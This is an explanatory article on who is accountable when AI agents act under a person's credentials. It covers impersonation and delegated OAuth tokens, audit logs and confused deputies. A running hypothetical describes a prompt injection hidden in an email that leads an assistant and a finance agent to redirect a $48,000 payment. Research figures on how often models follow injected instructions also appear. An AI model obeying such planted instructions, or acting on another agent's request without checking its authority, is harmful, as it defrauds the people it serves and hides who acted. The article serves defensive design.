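# Who is accountable when an AI agent acts through a human's credentials

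## How an AI agent comes to act under a person's name

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some freedom over the steps. A tool is any software the model can operate, such as an email search, a web browser or a payments system. Many agents reach their tools through a person's login, so the systems they work in record that person as the one who acted. This usually causes no problems. But when money goes to the wrong account, somebody has to work out who sent it, whether anyone had permitted it and who bears the loss. The record is poor evidence for this because it names the person even if the agent made the transfer.

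What separates an agent from a chatbot is action. A chatbot produces text, whereas an agent, as South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, defines it for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, takes actions based on decisions that the model makes as it runs. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add that a human supervises only to a limited degree. (The project's current web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has "SI agents", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper had "AI agents". The subject is the same.)

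Agents also differ from older business software in how people instruct them. Clicking a button marked "Pay" leaves a clear record of what the person wanted, but when someone forwards a long email thread to an agent with a one-line request, the agent has to infer both the task and the limits of its permission from the text. South treats this ambiguity as a main reason agents need new rules for login and permission.

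### Logins, permissions and logs

Dana, a hypothetical accounts-payable clerk, pays her employer's suppliers. Each morning she types a password into the accounting system, which checks it against her account. This step is called authentication. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1970s tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines it as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. The password is a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of who is asking. To save Dana from typing it again on every page, the system gives her browser another credential, a session cookie, which the browser sends with each later request.

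After authentication, the system checks each request against the account's list of permissions (authorization). Dana's account can open invoices, edit supplier records and release payments, but it cannot open the payroll. If the list allows a request, the system carries it out and logs the time, the account, the operation and the record affected.

The name on that line comes from the credential. The system looks up which account the cookie belongs to and copies the account's name into the log. It cannot detect who is at the keyboard, so if a colleague approves an invoice on Dana's unlocked computer, the log still shows Dana's name. The log line alone therefore shows only that someone or something presented a valid credential for Dana's account and that the account had the necessary permission.

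The same holds when a program presents the credential. The name in the log doesn't show whether the person or an agent acted, though some logs also hold timings or network addresses that hint at a program. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in saying that no later log can be used to distinguish an agent's action with a person's credential from the person's own. Protecting the log from tampering doesn't solve the problem. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists auditability beside authentication and authorization, and uses the term to mean that all parties can check that claims and credentials remain unaltered. A log can pass that check and still carry the wrong name, because the system recorded the wrong name in the first place.

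### Five ways an agent gets access

The quickest way to let an agent act under a person's name is to have it use a browser session that is already open. The agent runs on Dana's computer and clicks the buttons she would click. Her cookie goes out with every request, so the log shows Dana as the user. South warns that agents working through the screen bypass the controls that services build into their APIs, the interfaces meant for programs. An agent run under a person's account on their own computer can also impersonate the user and has broad access, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo.

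South and colleagues give a hypothetical example of what can go wrong when a service cannot tell an agent from the person whose credentials it uses. An agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's basic credentials, and the portal gives it access to every record, as it would the physician. The records include a video assessment with a specialist's voice recording, which the agent cannot process because it only handles text. The agent produces a diagnosis from the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had been able to identify the user as an agent, it could have flagged the video for a human to review.

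Another common method is for the user to paste an API key or a personal token into the agent's settings. Many services let users generate these long strings of characters, which a program can present in place of a password. The log again shows Dana if the agent uses her personal token, but it shows the application if the service issued the key to an application. According to the NIST post, such a key does not prove who is calling, because anyone who obtains the string can use it, and people often leave these strings unprotected in configuration files and logs. An entry made with Dana's token might therefore come from Dana, her agent or a thief.

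A company may instead run its agents through a shared service account, which belongs to no individual. Several programs, and sometimes several people, use it. The log then shows something like "finance-service", which avoids putting Dana's name on things she did not do but doesn't identify anyone else. The problem is older than AI. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protection group" for a single computer identity that several individuals use.

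A delegated token takes more care to set up. When a user connects a calendar app to an email account, for example, the app sends them to the email service's own login page, which lists what the app is asking for. If the user agrees, the service issues the app an access token, a credential that lets software call the service within stated limits. The app never sees the password. The operations the token permits are called its scope. The contents of the service's log depend on how the service and the token are built. South reports that services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it. Some tokens identify only the user, while others also identify the agent. With the second kind, the log can record who authorised the action and which agent performed it.

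Finally, the company can give the agent its own identity, credentials and permissions. The log then shows the agent's name, such as "invoice-agent-3", but a reader cannot tell from the name alone who the agent was working for.

How common is each arrangement? The best figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how their organisations represent an agent when it acts. Respondents could give more than one answer:

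| How the agent appears | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Identity of an application or workload (a running program) | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

Baron also reports that 68% of respondents could not "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's. The report's summary omits "very", but the 68% presumably includes organisations that can tell the two apart fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly.

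A separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that agents most commonly log in with static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts. Strata, which sponsored the survey, gives the figures as 44%, 43% and 35%, and says that only 28% of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. That is a much harder test than the one 69% said they could meet, which probably explains much of the gap. Strata and Aembit, which sponsored Baron's survey, both sell identity products, and both surveys collected opinions from staff without inspecting logs. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but agents borrowing people's identities is clearly an ordinary practice, and the NIST post also describes giving an agent one's credentials as a common pattern.

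### Four questions about one action

Suppose a chain of garden centres runs an agent that reorders stock, and the agent orders 4,000 bags of compost when the shops need 400. It uses the permissions of a stock manager, who connected it to her account. The company's rules make the operations director answerable for purchasing, so the director has to explain the order to the board. The company is the buyer, so it owes the supplier the price.

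This invented example separates four things that people often call "responsibility". Attribution means establishing which person or program performed an action, in this case the agent. Authority is the technical or legal permission for an action, which here came from the stock manager. Accountability means having to explain an action and face its consequences, and it falls on the director. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or exposure to a legal penalty, in this case the company's duty to pay.

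Attribution can have several parts when more than one agent is involved. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, separately identifies who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. It also requires the record to distinguish the user from an agent acting for them.

What an agent can do often differs from what it is authorized to do. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use "grant" for the part of a user's authority that passes to an agent for a task, and "approval" for a person's explicit consent to a sensitive operation. On their account, a tool's availability shows only what an agent can invoke. The stock manager's account could order any quantity of compost, but that does not mean she had agreed to 4,000 bags.

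Companies often have no agreed answer on who is accountable. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on the same survey as Baron. Asked who is responsible when an agent does something unintended, 28% of organisations named security or IT, 25% named development or engineering, and 18% named business or product owners. Another 15% were unsure.

### "Principal" and "agent" in computing and in law

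In computer security, a principal is an entity that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A principal need not be human, and Zhou and Zhang include users, agents and services. The term "security principal" avoids confusion with the legal meaning of "principal".

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US law, define agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees to have another person, the agent, act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning it carries duties of loyalty. The agent also has the power to change the principal's legal relations with third parties (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Both parties in this definition are persons. The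 term "AI agent" uses "agent" in the computing sense and does not make the software a legal agent.

The computing term "principal" seems to have come from the legal one. Danisch (2006), in the mailing-list post *History and definition of the term 'principal'?*, traces it to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who used it for whoever had to pay for the computer time a program used. Back then, the computer centre billed whoever was named on the account.

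Computer security and law use the word "principal" differently. Dana's account is a security principal in the accounting system, but Dana herself is legally an agent because she pays suppliers on behalf of her employer, the legal principal.

### The payment in Dana's name

In this invented example, Dana has connected an AI assistant to her mailbox and to the accounting system. The accounting system has issued the assistant an access token for her account, with a scope that covers all her usual work: reading invoices, editing supplier records and releasing payments. One morning she asks the assistant to summarise the unpaid invoices in her mailbox.

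One of the emails comes from a fraudster and contains instructions in text that Dana cannot see on her screen. They call for a change to a supplier's bank details and an immediate payment. The assistant wrongly treats this text as part of its task, an error known as prompt injection. It passes the work, along with Dana's token, to a finance agent, a second program that the company uses for supplier records and payments. The finance agent replaces the supplier's bank details with those of an account that the fraudster controls and pays out $48,000. At no point does either program ask Dana to approve anything. The accounting system's log reads:

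| Time | User | Operation | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:16 | Dana | Edit supplier record | Bank details changed |
| 10:42:19 | Dana | Release payment | $48,000 |

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns of emails containing malicious prompts aimed at agents that monitor a mailbox. It also describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The actions appear under the agent's own trusted identity and the logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

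In Dana's case, the log is correct by the accounting system's rules because the token was valid, belonged to her account and had a scope that covered both operations. But the finance agent performed them on instructions that originated with a stranger, and Dana had asked only for a summary. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. The log also doesn't establish who at the company must explain the payment, or whether the company, its bank, a software supplier or Dana bears the loss.

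If the token had identified both the agent and Dana, and the accounting system's log had recorded both, the "User" column could have read "finance agent, for Dana". Booth and colleagues propose work on access systems that can distinguish agents from people, and on records that tie each action to the program that took it.

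## Impersonation and delegation

Identity engineers call the arrangement behind the log entry "Dana" impersonation, and the one behind "finance agent, for Dana" delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the standard definitions of both. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published it as RFC 8693. OAuth is the set of rules under which a calendar app, for example, gets an access token for somebody's email account.

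Suppose program A works for person B. In impersonation, A receives all the rights that B has within a defined context, and a service receiving A's requests in that context cannot distinguish A from B. In delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the service can identify A as B's representative.

An agent impersonates Dana when the service receiving its request cannot tell the two apart. Dana may have agreed to this, and the server that issues the tokens may know about it, so the term does not imply fraud here. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonating token can have a narrow scope, a short life or even a single use. A token that lets the finance agent read invoices for five minutes still impersonates Dana if it names only her. Narrowing an agent's permissions therefore limits the damage it can do, but the log will still show Dana's name instead of the agent's.

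### Exchanging one token for another

The standard describes how a program hands in one token and gets a different one back. In the original story, the assistant passed Dana's token to the finance agent, which used it directly. Suppose instead that the company has an authorization server, a login server that issues tokens, and that the finance agent must get a fresh token there before it can use the accounting system. The steps are:

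1. Dana logs in to the authorization server and agrees that the finance agent may act for her. The server issues a token that identifies her, called the subject token.
2. The finance agent logs in with its own credential and gets a token that identifies it, called the actor token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a new one, stating which system it wants to use and what scope it needs.
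4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether company policy lets this agent act for Dana in that system with that scope.
5. If so, the server issues the new token, and the agent presents it to the accounting system.

The standard covers only the exchange, from step 3 onwards. It leaves the company to decide how Dana consents and what she reads beforehand.

The actor token is optional, and a request without one can only produce impersonation. A developer can easily overlook the omission because the token they get back still works. Even when the request includes an actor token, the authorization server's settings determine whether the result is delegation, in which the new token names the agent, or impersonation, in which it doesn't.

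The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Dana cancels her original token, the agent's new token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. In the standard's examples, the new tokens last between one minute and one hour.

### Two tokens and their log lines

The new token is often a JSON Web Token, a piece of text made up of named fields called claims, which the issuer normally signs. This is one that impersonates Dana, decoded and without its expiry time and signature:

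```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "invoices.read suppliers.edit payments.release"
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the issuer and "aud" the system that should accept the token. The "sub" claim, short for subject, identifies the person whose rights the token carries. When the finance agent uses this token to pay the fraudster, the accounting system logs:

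| Time | User | Operation | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:19 | Dana | Release payment | $48,000 |

The delegated token has one more claim, "act", which identifies the actor:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "finance-agent" },
  "scope": "invoices.read suppliers.edit payments.release"
}
```

If the accounting system records both names, its log reads:

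| Time | User | Operation | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:19 | finance-agent, for Dana | Release payment | $48,000 |

An investigator who saw the second line would first ask what the agent had been working on, rather than why Dana released the payment. But the money would have gone out in either case, because both tokens permit payments. If the agent's token had allowed only "invoices.read", the accounting system would have refused the payment, whether or not the token named the agent. The second line also omits the assistant, which read the fraudster's email and passed on its instructions. A token can list earlier actors by nesting one "act" claim inside another, which becomes important in longer chains of agents.

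The second line also does not prove that the agent made the payment. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A thief with a copy of the delegated token, or an engineer who borrowed the finance agent's credential, would leave the same entry.

A related claim, "may_act", can go into Dana's subject token before the exchange. It identifies a party that is allowed to become the actor:

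```
"may_act": { "sub": "finance-agent" }
```

The authorization server can use this claim in step 4. If another program obtained Dana's token and tried to exchange it, the server could refuse because "may_act" does not name that program. The check would not have stopped the fraudster, because the claim names the finance agent and the agent itself did the wrong thing. The claim only identifies a party and has no place for a task or a maximum payment. The server can also rely on it to approve impersonation, so a "may_act" claim in Dana's original token does not guarantee an "act" claim in the new one.

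### What an application's ID identifies

Many tokens already contain a "client_id" claim, which identifies the application that requested the token. A log with Dana's name and this ID could show that the payment came through the finance agent's software and not through Dana's browser, though it may not fully replace the "act" claim.

But an application ID does not show who chose the action. Some applications can be operated by either a person or an agent, and requests from both can carry the same ID. The ID also stays the same across runs, so if forty clerks use the finance agent, some with several tasks going at once, all of those runs may share one ID. South calls the client ID uninformative and notes that it does not distinguish agents from ordinary programs. South argues that identifying an agent properly requires knowing which instance took the action and what kind of system it was.

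Automatic registration causes the opposite problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, has let applications register themselves with a server and receive an ID immediately. South warns that such open registration creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation. An investigator could then trace an ID to a single client without finding a person or organisation to contact.

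The "act" claim can be just as vague. In the token above, "finance-agent" could refer to any run of that program. The company would have to give each run its own identifier, such as "finance-agent-run-8841", and keep a separate record of what that run was asked to do.

### The case for replacing impersonation

South and colleagues say that when an agent contacts a service, the service should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific actions it is about to take. They call an arrangement that makes all three checks possible "authenticated delegation".

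Their design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user and is the kind people already use to log in to websites. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. It can also summarise the agent's goal and include an address where services can report what the agent did. The user signs the delegation token, whereas in the token exchange described earlier, the authorization server issues the token that names both parties. The user's signature is meant to prevent forgery and to show that the user knowingly granted those permissions.

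Much of the argument for delegation concerns limits. A user can tell an agent in its prompt to stay within a budget, but the service never receives that instruction, and the model may misread it or a prompt injection may override it. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight. Rather than have the user paste a credit card number into the prompt, they would have the booking service store the card, recognise the agent and enforce a spending limit. Dana's company could similarly let agents prepare payments but allow only people to release them. An accounting system can apply that rule only if it can distinguish Dana from her agent. This control seems a better reason for delegation than tidier logs, since it could have stopped the $48,000 from leaving.

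The paper also considers agents that deal with each other. For example, a hospital's agent might submit a claim to an insurer's agent. Without proof of identity on both sides, a malicious agent could pose as the hospital and submit false claims. Websites that want to keep out bots could use delegation to admit agents that act for a verified person, instead of blocking all agents. A person could also give the same assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service could refuse an attempt to use work documents to fill in a personal form.

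The scheme's main weakness is that it identifies only agents that present the right tokens. Dana could still give an agent her password, and the accounting system would treat it as Dana. Delegation will displace impersonation only if it is about as convenient, or if services start rejecting agents that do not identify themselves. A signed delegation token also shows only that Dana granted a permission, not that she wanted this particular payment.

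In a later paper for the OpenID Foundation, from October 2025, South recommends that the identity industry replace impersonation with delegation. Access tokens should identify the user in "sub" and the agent in "act" or a similar claim. A gateway in front of the service could then read and log both names, and apply separate rules to people and agents. According to South, today's failure to distinguish users from agents creates "a black hole for accountability and forensics".

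South also thinks existing OAuth rules work well when one organisation controls both the login server and the systems the agent uses, and the user is present while the agent works. Dana's company fits that description, so it would not need to wait for new standards. The problems are harder when agents use systems in more than one organisation or keep working long after the user has left.

Delegation poses a privacy risk, which South acknowledges. Records that let an auditor follow an agent from service to service can also reveal a great deal about the person it works for. Jones and colleagues advise issuers to put as little personal information as possible in tokens, and say a pseudonym may sometimes be enough. A pseudonym could work reasonably well here, because Dana's employer could look up who was behind it but an outside supplier could not.

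### Why impersonation persists

The token-exchange standard by Jones and colleagues defines both impersonation and delegation, gives an example of each, and leaves the choice to local policy and the systems a company already has. Allowing both is practical because many services were built with a single field for the user and have no way to represent someone acting for that user.

Support for the "act" claim is also uneven. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications provide no consistent way to represent the actor in different kinds of token, or for login servers and services to signal that they support it. A company might therefore add the claim to its tokens without knowing whether its accounting system will use it. If the system reads only "sub", the log will still name only Dana, even though the company set up delegation.

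For older services, South suggests using a gateway that accepts a token naming both Dana and the agent, then swaps it for the plain API key the service expects. This lets the agent use the service, but only the gateway's log can show both names. The service's log shows only the key's owner, so an investigator would have to match the two logs, perhaps by time and amount.

An agent's identity can also be lost when it works through MCP. The agent may log in properly to an MCP server, which then makes its own request to the service where the work takes place. When South's paper came out, MCP had not fully standardised how the server should identify itself in that request, and developers often built their own solutions, so the request could easily omit the agent's identity.

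For a company with an older accounting system, impersonation through token exchange is still much better than a copied cookie. The authorization server can require the agent to identify itself before issuing a token in Dana's name, record the request, and set a short expiry time. Jones and colleagues warn against skipping the identity check, because anyone who stole one token could then exchange it for others.

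### Hard cases

An agent working in Dana's open browser session sends only her cookie, so it is impersonating her. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish such an agent's actions from the user's. Companies that sell fraud and bot protection still try. Arkose Labs, for example, looks for a mouse pointer that jumps across the screen or moves much less than a person's would. An accounting system with this kind of software might flag the activity at 10:42 as possibly an agent's, and a record of that could be valuable later. But the record would not show which agent it was or whether Dana had authorised it.

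A proposal called Web Bot Auth goes further by having agents attach a cryptographic signature to their web requests. The accounting system would then receive Dana's cookie and proof of which company's platform the agent runs on. This no longer fits the definition of impersonation, because the signature shows that the request does not come directly from Dana. It is not quite delegation either, because the signature identifies a platform that may serve many users and contains no evidence that Dana gave this agent a task. According to Arkose Labs' company news, its chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, has made the similar point that a verified signature shows where an agent comes from but not what it is allowed to do.

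Some API keys have no field for a user. If the finance agent uses Dana's personal key, it is impersonating her. If it uses its own key, it appears in the accounting system to be acting for itself. Jones and colleagues note that impersonation and delegation do not cover every situation, and give the example of a program acting on its own behalf. But the finance agent is working for Dana, and the log has no field to record that.

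A developer might get around this by having the agent write "requested by Dana" in the payment description. That could count as delegation under the standard's looser wording, which describes a program using its own credentials with "an annotation of some form" about whom it represents. But the note is very weak evidence, because the agent wrote it and a prompt injection could make the agent write anyone's name. An "act" token from the authorization server is more reliable, because the server validated tokens for both Dana and the agent before issuing it.

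In the last case, a service receives the "act" claim but does not log it. This is delegation when the payment is made, and the accounting system could use the agent's identity to refuse a large transfer. A week later, the log shows only Dana, as it would after impersonation. The authorization server may still have recorded that the finance agent obtained a token for Dana at 10:41. But if that token was valid for an hour, and Dana was also releasing payments that morning, the record does not show which payments were hers. The accounting system would need to have logged which token was used for each payment.

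### How much agent traffic is undeclared

The Cloud Security Alliance survey described earlier shows that many organisations run agents through shared accounts or people's identities. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a later Alliance note reporting that 52% of respondents said agents sometimes or often inherit access meant for people or other systems. That figure is only a rough guide, because the note combines several vendor-sponsored surveys with different methods, and the Alliance describes the note as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed.

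Arkose Labs analysed activity on its customers' live sites, including sites in banking, gaming, technology and travel, from July to September 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that 97.7% of the agent sessions Arkose classed as legitimate included no verified disclosure of identity. About 65% of Arkose's customers had encountered agents on protected pages such as logins, registrations and checkouts.

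The 97.7% does not mean that nearly all agents borrow somebody's account, because an agent that registers a new account or buys something as a guest may have no existing user to impersonate. The figure also depends on Arkose's judgement of which sessions came from agents and which of those were legitimate. Lagonsin does not say how many sessions there were, and companies that buy fraud protection may not have typical traffic. Some agents probably passed as people and were not counted, which would make the true share of undeclared sessions higher. But agents that use delegated tokens through an API may never visit a login page, so most of them would be missing from this kind of data.

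Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, may also have had a large effect. Its sessions rose more than thirtyfold in September, while traffic from other agents stayed broadly flat. Muse appears on networks as an ordinary Chrome browser, and Arkose counts it as a legitimate agent that does not identify itself.

Arkose Labs has a commercial interest because it sells Agent Trust Manager, a product that classifies agent traffic as coming from a customer, an authorised agent or an attacker. It also lists Meta among the companies it works with. Its data nevertheless suggests that judging agents by their behaviour can be misleading. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions from another agent, Instinct, as medium or high risk because Instinct used techniques common among attackers, but it linked none of those sessions to an attack.

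Stojan also reports an earlier Arkose survey of 300 enterprise leaders, in which only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

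## Confused deputies and chains of agents

Adding the finance agent's name to the log would not have stopped the $48,000 payment, because the agent had permission to make it. The agent used that permission for a fraudster. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority for them. The problem is decades older than language models, and the case it is named after shows why checking who is asking does not solve it.

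### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Customers could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. It kept these in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it special permission to write to files there.

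Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging information. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging information overwrote the billing records.

The operating system had correctly identified the compiler as the source of the request, and the compiler had permission to write to that directory. Checking the customer's permissions instead would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from saving its statistics, because customers couldn't write to the statistics file either. The correct decision depended on which of its two jobs the compiler was doing, but the request contained only a file name.

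Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse any output file in its own directory, but some customers might have a good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare eventually let programs "switch hats", so that the compiler could specify whether a request relied on its own permission or the customer's. That would have protected the billing file, but some other programs needed more than two hats, and the system had kinds of permission that did not involve files.

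Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler "serv[ing] two masters" with no way to keep their authority separate. The code that saved the debugging information was correct when the programmer wrote it and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. A company can make the same mistake by connecting a payments tool to an assistant that previously only read email.

### Permission that comes with the request

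The compiler had what security researchers call ambient authority. This kind of permission comes from the account a program runs under or the credentials it can reach. It applies to everything the program does, and the program never has to specify which permission it is using. An assistant with a token for all of Dana's usual work has ambient authority over every invoice, supplier record and payment she can access.

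Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. GNU's *confused deputy*, a short reference page, describes the problem as a possible consequence of separating those two functions. With capabilities, a customer would give the compiler a capability for an output file instead of a file name. A customer who could not write to the billing file would have no such capability to give. The compiler would use its own separate capability to write the statistics.

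In Dana's case, the request to summarise her unpaid invoices would come with a token that only let the agent read those invoices. The fraudster's email could still include a bank account number and an instruction to pay, but the agent would not have permission to make the payment, and the email could not grant it.

Researchers disagree on whether Dana's case counts as a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrow definition, in which an agent becomes a confused deputy when it is permitted to access a resource but the user is not. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own access. Dana's case does not meet this definition, because she is the authenticated user and has permission to release payments.

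*Silent Egress* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the cases. In the classic problem, it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, while with a language model it is unclear what the user intended. The broader definition, in which the deputy serves somebody who lacks the authority, covers both, since the fraudster had no authority in the accounting system. A company that adopts the narrow definition might check only that the user had permission, and the $48,000 payment would pass that check.

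### When the deputy is a language model

Hardy's compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging information, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model has no such division. Dana's request and the fraudster's email reach it as text in a single input, and the model predicts what text should come next. ITPro, in *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that for a model "there is only ever 'next token'". ("Token" here means a small piece of text, not a credential.)

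The NCSC's December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, which programmers can prevent by sending commands and data to the database separately. The NCSC doubts that anyone will find an equally complete fix for prompt injection, and suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a cyber-security news site, reports the agency's view that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. This seems right about the model itself but too pessimistic about the software around it, because an accounting system can block a payment however confused the model is.

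The model's decision is also probabilistic. An operating system gives the same result whenever the same program makes the same request under the same rules, but a model may ignore a malicious instruction one day and follow it the next. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models with access to tools in a sandbox. The material the models read contained a request for an unauthorised action, presented as necessary for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models of the kind companies use for large volumes of work attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. One flagship never attempted it, and two of the cheaper models always did.

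The wording of the instruction made a large difference. One model, GLM-4.7, attempted the action in 28% of trials when the instruction was crude and in every trial when it seemed to be part of the task. These figures count attempts, which the sandbox blocked, not successful frauds. All the models also predate today's flagships, but even a lower rate would be a problem for a company whose agents read thousands of emails a day. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that current defences partly reduce the risk but are not a general solution.

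Another difference is that an agent's authority comes from several parties, whereas Tymshare controlled the operating system, the compiler and the billing file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* divides an agent system into five layers: the user, the organisation that sets the agent up, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. Dana supplies the task, her employer chooses the tools, the assistant decides what to pass on and the finance agent carries it out. Each party can easily assume that another has checked whether Dana wanted the result.

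Common software for building agents does little to fill the gap. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe, a payments company. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the agent may use a tool with a particular account number or amount. In a demonstration with a simulated business, LangChain's normal process carried out a request to redirect the business's payouts to an attacker's account.

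Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, blocked the same request because the account was not on a list of verified accounts. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, although an earlier version had let through an amount that was not a number. The model must not be able to change the list. At Dana's company, for example, the finance agent changed the supplier's bank details at 10:42:16 and paid three seconds later. A check that compared the payment with the supplier record would have approved it, because the agent had just entered the fraudster's account in that record.

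### Dana's payment, hop by hop

Four steps led from the fraudster to the accounting system. At each one, a reasonable check passed.

| Step | Check that passes | Fact lost |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives in Dana's mailbox | The address is Dana's | None: the mailbox still shows the outside sender |
| The assistant reads the mailbox | Dana has given it access to her mail | Which instructions came from Dana and which from the sender |
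| The assistant passes the work to the finance agent | The assistant supplies Dana's valid token | That Dana asked only for a summary |
| The finance agent uses the accounting system | The token is valid and covers both operations | That either agent took part |

The finance agent had little chance of noticing the problem, because it received a routine request and a valid token from a program it normally works with. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that agents may accept instructions or summaries from other agents without verifying their authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, adds that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

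Reid and colleagues describe a version in which the first agent lacks permission for an action and asks a second agent that has it. Dana's assistant did not need a second agent, because its own token already covered payments. But if the company had limited the assistant to reading and given the finance agent its own credential for payments, the assistant could have passed on the same instructions and the finance agent could have made the same payment. Restricting the agent that reads outside email is therefore not enough if another agent will do whatever it asks.

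*Authorization Architectures* recommends tracking delegation and provenance separately. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, here from Dana to the assistant to the finance agent. The provenance graph records where the content behind an action came from, here from the fraudster's email to the assistant to the finance agent. Both paths end at the same payment, but the accounting system's log contains only Dana's name, a fragment of the delegation path. Prompt injection causes misattribution here because the log correctly records whose authority the agent used, but a reader takes it as a record of who wanted the payment.

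The review proposes checking both graphs whenever an agent uses a tool. *SARC* similarly proposes labelling material from outside the organisation with its source, and blocking or escalating a high-stakes action that depends on untrusted material. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead forbids dangerous combinations of actions within one session, and enforces the rule outside the model. With this control, no data-theft attack succeeded on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On a third benchmark, attacks through two types of tool succeeded because the system had misclassified what those tools did. Performance on useful interactive tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points.

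These results concern stolen data, not fraudulent payments, but Dana's company could adopt a similar rule that prevents a session from changing bank details once it has read outside email. That rule would have stopped the fraud. It would also block some legitimate work, since suppliers do announce new bank details by email, and a person would have to make those changes.

### Recording a longer chain in a token

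A token can carry more of the delegation graph than the accounting system's log did. If the assistant and then the finance agent each obtained a new token from the authorization server, the second token could name both in nested "act" claims:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  },
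  "scope": "invoices.read suppliers.edit payments.release"
}
```

The outermost "act" claim identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. The token therefore shows that the assistant acted for Dana first and the finance agent acts for her now. An investigator with this token would know to look at what the assistant had been reading.

The accounting system cannot use that information to make its decision. Under the token-exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". This is convenient for services because they don't need to know anything about programs further up the chain, but it relies on the authorization server having already applied any policy about those programs. The most suspicious thing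 about Dana's payment is that it began with a program that reads outside email, and under the standard the accounting system must disregard this.

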